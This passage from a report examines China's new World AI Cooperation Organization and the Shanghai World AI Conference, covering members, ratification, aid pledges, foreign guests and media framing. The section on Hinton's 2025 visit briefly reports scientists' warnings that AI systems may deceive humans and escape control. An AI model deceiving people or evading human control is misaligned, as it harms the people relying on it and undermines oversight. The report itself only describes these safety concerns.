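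SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, while encouraging them to build open-source projects together. The third is to support the UN, including the Global Digital Compact. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and interoperability among WAICO's main functions. The emphasis seems to have moved since 2025, when Ma wanted to begin with guidelines.

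None of these accounts mentions inspections, penalties or limits on what members may build. As they describe it, a government that joins commits itself to an organisation and its aims, not to any particular rule about AI. If rules were added later, it would matter a great deal how the Council votes and whether its decisions bind members who disagree.

### Members and ratification

Eight more governments signed within about two weeks. Ministers from Brunei and Togo came to a ceremony on 31 July, while resident diplomats signed for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The regions below follow SESEC's grouping, which counts Russia in Asia.

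| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Kenya, Ethiopia, Zambia, Mozambique, South Africa, Lesotho | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
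| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half the world's territory and population. China and Russia account for a large share of both. India and Thailand are not on the list, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the 2026 conference.

A signature on an agreement like this usually shows that a government intends to join, and the obligations begin after it ratifies or accepts the text. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and WAICO had 38 founding members. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports his remarks but does not name the 38th member.

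Russia followed China in accepting the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting it, and Russia's foreign ministry is to notify the Chinese government, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), published on 18 November. China and Russia are the first two members known to have accepted the agreement.

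WAICO is not yet operating. SESEC described WAICO's leadership and governance as unsettled after the July signings, and in November Guo was still promising to turn it into a working institution. Xinhua's report of his remarks includes no opening date or budget and does not name a head. Kazakhstan has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

### Xi's aid pledges

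The promises in Xi's keynote are easier to measure than any of WAICO's known aims. He said China would provide 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years. He also said it would set up AI application centres with six groups of countries: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. China is also to bring Mazu, an AI early-warning system for dangerous weather, to 30 countries.

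These are China's own promises, and the WAICO agreement doesn't oblige it to keep them. The training offer is also modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of China's 37 WAICO partners if nobody else received any. That could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists, but it wouldn't give a large country the workforce to build its own AI industry.

There is little public sign of delivery so far. Vladimir Norov, a former head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation who now chairs a Central Asian AI association, told Xinhua's Russian service (2026) at the end of July that Mazu "could" become a pilot project for the region, where water and climate are pressing concerns. In November Guo spoke of practical cooperation and capacity building, but Xinhua's report gives no figures for trainees or centres. Four months is early for a five-year programme. Mazu, the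 weather system, should be the easiest of the three to check, because that only requires finding out whether national weather services use it.

### What is WAICO for?

China presents WAICO as an answer to a request from poorer countries. CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster, covered a government press conference in June and described the project as multilateralism in practice and a response to calls from the Global South to close the digital divide. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily after the ratification, argued that technology is advancing rapidly while governance is fragmented and developing countries are badly under-represented.

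*China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026) gives the most developed version of this case. Xiao Qian, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that export controls on chips and limits on access to computing power are creating new divides, and that separate national rules will burden governments and companies with conflicting standards. She writes that for many developing countries, using AI in health, farming and schools is more urgent than debating how to govern the most advanced models.

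The complaint about representation is fair. Canada and France started the Global Partnership on AI, which is now hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The partnership has one African member, Senegal, while WAICO has 13. The argument about fragmentation is weaker, since WAICO adds another place where governments make rules. Norov answers that WAICO can coordinate other models of governance through compatible standards and mutual recognition of risk assessments, but it would first need standards and assessments that others trust.

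Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States. In DigiChina's forum, she called it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership, and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese technology. She said China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful, but thought this offer might be more attractive to countries that cannot afford the best American models. She wanted to see a broader range of countries join before she believed in it. The nine that have joined since then hardly provide that range, as the eight whose names are public include no large Western democracy.

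But at least three countries, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, so the membership does not divide neatly into camps.

WAICO's relation to the UN is harder to judge. It is outside the UN system, but supporting the UN is one of its priorities, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Alvin Wang Graylin, writing in Graylin and colleagues, offers two readings. WAICO may be a parallel institution that China uses to set standards and create dependence before the UN agrees on anything binding. Or it may fit the UN's plans, because Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI that would pay for much the same things: skills, data and affordable computing power.

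The Geneva dialogue supports the second reading in one respect, because it showed that governments other than China's want the capacity building WAICO is meant to provide. UN members and other groups sent in more than 1,500 submissions. Governments gave priority to capacity building, while most non-government groups ranked safety first.

Graylin thinks the competitive reading is right about China's intent and the other reading is right about the programme's content. So he advises Western governments to engage, for instance as observers or in technical work on testing, and to connect WAICO's programmes with the UN fund. This seems sensible as long as WAICO mainly trains people and arranges projects. It would be riskier if the Council started writing standards, because observers may be able to speak there but not vote. Graylin suggests watching for a first substantive work programme and for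 any OECD member that asks to be an observer.

SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Most members have limited AI capabilities, so an organisation that matches supply with demand will often match them with Chinese suppliers, even if its rules favour no one.

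Kazakhstan shows that a country can join without becoming dependent on China. Three weeks before the Shanghai ceremony, its AI minister signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chains, in Washington. Kazakhstan is the only country in both groups, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October 2026 by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and its two main Kazakh-language models are built on weights from Meta. China supplies other parts of the system. Relying on American supply also has risks. Kazakhstan had to wait for a US export licence for the first supercomputer.

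Few WAICO members can bargain like that. Kazakhstan has oil revenue, an AI ministry and a planned $10 billion data centre project with an American partner, whereas Lesotho or Togo may receive only one serious offer. These governments want fairly concrete things from the organisation. In Shanghai, for example, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. China's draft export controls could limit part of that access, regardless of what WAICO's Council decides.

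## Who comes from abroad, and what does their presence show?

The best-known foreign guests at the first WAIC were American technology executives. In 2026, the best-known were the UN secretary-general and the leaders of three Asian countries.

### From company executives to heads of government

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each sent a senior executive in 2018. Amazon and Microsoft also announced that they would open research branches in Shanghai, according to the South China Morning Post. The trade war had begun by then, but American companies were still expanding in China. The next year Elon Musk, whose company Tesla was building a car factory in the city, debated the future of AI on stage with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

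| Year | Prominent foreign guests | How they took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Jay Yagnik (Google), Swami Sivasubramanian (Amazon), Harry Shum (Microsoft) | In person |
| 2019 | Elon Musk (Tesla) | In person |
| 2021 | Henry Kissinger, former US secretary of state | Probably by video |
| 2023 | Elon Musk | By video |
| 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | In person |
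| 2026 | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, president of Kazakhstan; Hun Manet, prime minister of Cambodia; Anutin Charnvirakul, prime minister of Thailand; António Guterres, UN secretary-general | In person |

Kissinger's remote appearance in 2021 is an inference. He was 98, China's borders were mostly closed, and the opening ceremony mixed online and in-person speakers, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering's *2021 World Artificial Intelligence Conference Held in Shanghai* (2021). All four guests in 2026 spoke in person. Xinhua's *2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026) has photographs of them speaking at the ceremony. Guterres also gave remarks at the 2025 opening, but the official summary translated by Geopolitechs doesn't say whether he was there in person.

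### Have the Americans stopped coming?

Thome writes that WAIC's international role grew while US representation declined, and that none of the famous Western technologists or former officials who attended in earlier years came in 2026. The change began before 2026. Harry Shum attended in 2018 as an executive vice-president of Microsoft, but he no longer held that post when he returned in 2025 to interview a former head of Google.

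The official attendance figures are not enough to establish or rule out a decline. The Shanghai Municipal Government counted 432 foreign speakers in 2026 but did not give their nationalities. It also counted 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reported 12 major prizewinners in 2025. Those totals can include scientists who work in China, such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who heads a research institute in Shanghai.

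Some Americans did attend in 2026, including Samm Sacks, Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, also attended and was quoted in the Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). *Where AI meets Shanghai* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026) reports that Bill Reichert, a partner at the American investment firm Pegasus Tech Ventures, spoke at a youth event and was impressed by glasses that translated Chinese speech into English subtitles. Thome is therefore right about famous guests and serving executives of the largest companies, but it is unknown whether fewer Americans attend overall.

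No account of any year's conference names a serving US official among the speakers, though junior US diplomats may have sat in the audience. Other Western governments have taken part. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, said in a speech at the 2025 opening that AI must not make inequalities worse.

### What Geoffrey Hinton wanted in 2025

Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, arrived in Shanghai on 22 July 2025, four days before the opening, on what was apparently his first visit to China. He had no product to sell. People familiar with his plans told Geopolitechs that he wanted to discuss AI systems that deceive people, and that a large conference with a serious interest in safety appealed to him.

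He first attended a separate meeting, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada began in 2023. The meeting produced the Shanghai Consensus, which Yao and other scientists presented on 25 July. The *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose head also signed the statement, quotes the statement's warning that future systems may "deceive humans and escape our control".

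The statement made three demands:

- Developers should test models thoroughly before deployment and bring in outside assessors. If a model could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, for example, the developer should tell the government about the risks.
- Countries should agree on limits that AI must never cross, and create a technical body where national safety agencies share information and agree on ways to check compliance.
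- Scientists and developers should invest in systems that are safe by design, instead of fixing problems after they appear.

The Shanghai Consensus is not a government text, though its name resembles that of the Shanghai Declaration and it came out the day before the 2025 Action Plan. Its signatories included Hinton, Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks of the American Center for AI Safety, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Consensus was more specific than the Action Plan, which named no threshold at which a developer should warn anyone.

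In his speech at the conference on 26 July, Hinton explained why he expects AI to learn faster than people. Copies of one model can run on many machines, learn different things and then pool what they have learned by averaging the numbers that store it. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, each carrying only about 100 bits of information. He compared today's AI to a cute tiger cub kept as a pet, which could become dangerous when it grows up.

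Hinton thought governments would work together to stop AI from escaping human control, though he didn't expect them to cooperate against every dangerous use of it. He said the techniques for making an AI benevolent may be "moderately independent" of those for making it smarter. If so, a country could share its safety methods without giving up its lead. This is the weakest step in the argument, because training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product, and companies and governments have reasons to keep such methods to themselves.

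The trip gave Hinton unusual access to senior officials. Before the conference, he joined Schmidt, Yao and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft, in meeting Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and urged experts to work together through WAIC. Hinton also told a vice-minister of science and technology that AI must stay under human control. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in these meetings, although the official summaries mention safety only in general terms.

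There is no evidence that Hinton prompted Xi's mention of loss of control a year later, and China's leaders were hearing about AI from their own scientists. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, also spoke at that year's WAIC and warned that AI could develop beyond human forecasts and control once it runs its own training.

Schmidt said governments had to agree on whether AI may control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own, according to Yicai Global's *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (2025).

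### What Guterres said in 2026

Guterres praised China in his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), calling Xi's 2023 initiative a strong sign of Chinese leadership and China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". He and Xi both warned that AI could create new historical injustices, and both asked for help for developing countries. Guterres also said a "handful of countries or a handful of companies" must not govern AI, a point similar to Li Qiang's complaint the year before.

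He differed from Xi on where governments should do the work. He said every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table has now been built" through the UN's Global Dialogue. He welcomed WAICO but kept the central role for the UN. He also asked for support for his proposed Global Fund for AI and a UN-backed network of training centres. More than 20 countries, including China, had already nominated centres for the network.

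Guterres also made several demands that are missing from the Chinese government's account of Xi's speech. He said that governments must protect human rights and that no AI system should reach a child before someone has proved it safe. He wanted the major AI companies to disclose their full environmental footprint and use renewable power by 2030, which would apply to Chinese companies as well as American ones. He did not repeat Xi's complaint about "overstretching" national security.

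The official summary of the ceremony leaves out most of this difference. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the four foreign speakers "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". It combined their remarks into a single statement about fairness, safety and development that did not mention human rights or children.

### How state media use the guests

Chinese state media often pick out a guest's praise. Thome cites a Xinhua report in which Schmidt recalled that China did not seem to have fully recognised AI's power when he visited in 2023, then praised the "tremendous progress" of Chinese models since. Nothing in that passage shows that Schmidt had come to Shanghai to argue for limits.

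The organisers' own press release, sent to foreign news outlets, was more balanced (WAIC, 2025). In it, Shum asks Schmidt about AI in China, and Schmidt turns to the lack of agreement on "who defines the boundaries of use". The organisers had little reason to hide this, since a call for countries to agree on rules fits China's message well.

In 2021 Kissinger told the conference that neither China nor the United States should seek a technological monopoly, and that progress required both to "agree on some limitations" (Walsh, 2021, *China, U.S. Should Avoid Trying to Monopolize Tech, Kissinger Says*). *Quotable quotes from WAIC 2021* (Shi, 2021), a selection for China Daily, featured his remarks about AI and the economy and the start of "a new world". A China Daily site for foreign investors treated Musk's 2023 video similarly, quoting his admiration for Chinese talent and drive in *The World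 Artificial Intelligence Conference 2023* (He, 2023). But China Daily also reported Musk's warning about superintelligence, so it did not simply remove uncomfortable remarks.

CGTN's July 2026 headline that global guests "praise" the founding of WAICO went further than its interviews. *World AI Conference* (Wu, 2026) quotes two people from UN bodies, who were both friendly but said little about the organisation itself. Golestan Radwan of the UN Environment Programme said the world needed more cooperation on AI, but added that the UN had much to contribute and offered her agency's help. Danil Kerimi, who helps oversee the UN's intellectual property agency, called Xi's plans exciting and said the promised training places were "a real number that will have to be met".

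### The case for going anyway

Foreign guests can't control how Chinese media quote them, so their reasons for attending have to outweigh that drawback. Much of what they gain comes from meetings away from the main stage. In 2025, for instance, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and groups from Oxford and Tsinghua universities held a workshop on early warning and crises involving advanced AI. The organisers barred anyone from attributing remarks to a speaker, so the discussion was of little use as publicity.

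In 2026, several of Graylin's Chinese contacts volunteered support for an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also heard a proposal based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on ways to avoid dangerous encounters despite their mutual distrust. For AI, the United States and China could begin with a shared vocabulary for incidents, a common reporting format and agreed thresholds for responding. But his contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, and several said AI diplomacy lacked a figure like Kissinger with standing in both countries.

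Triolo used his own panel to argue for independent testing organisations. According to Graylin and colleagues, he thinks the two countries can compete over AI and still cooperate on the science of evaluating it.

Sceptics answer that Beijing gives up little through such openings and that they could make its rules on political content look legitimate. Graylin accepts their view of Beijing's motives, but thinks an arrangement is worth having if it improves on the current situation and gives each side a new way to check the other. That test is reasonable for technical talks, but it gives a guest much less reason to join the opening ceremony, which is filmed and involves no verification.

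### Is anyone persuaded?

WAIC says its online audience grew from about 253 million in 2020 to over 2 billion in 2024, which Thome takes as a sign that China's pitch is paying off. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports more than 3 billion views for 2026. These figures come from the organisers and almost certainly count views, not people, since 2 billion people would be about a quarter of humanity and China Daily described the 2020 figure as "online views". The totals don't show how many views came from abroad, how long people watched or whether they agreed with the message.

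Governments' actions are better evidence than their speeches. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reports that Anutin praised China's leadership in AI and said Thailand was ready to work closely with China. But Thailand was not among the 29 countries that signed the WAICO agreement the day before his speech.

*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) reports some signatories' own reasons for joining WAICO. An Indonesian deputy minister described it as a route to "equitable technology transfer". Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs said it was "not necessarily at odds" with the American-led Pax Silica. Russia's deputy prime minister hoped to use WAICO to promote Russian AI abroad, where it would compete with China's.

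Chinese models may be doing more to win support than the speeches. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's governance proposals would gain little support without these models, and cites nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads show demand for cheap, adaptable software, but they don't show support for China's views on governance. Johanna Costigan writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Beijing faces another obstacle, because its claim to be part of the developing world is becoming harder to believe as its economic power grows.

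Richer countries are less receptive. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, called their lack of trust China's biggest structural disadvantage in AI (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). None of these assessments draws on opinion polls, so they are better evidence about governments and software users than about the foreign public.
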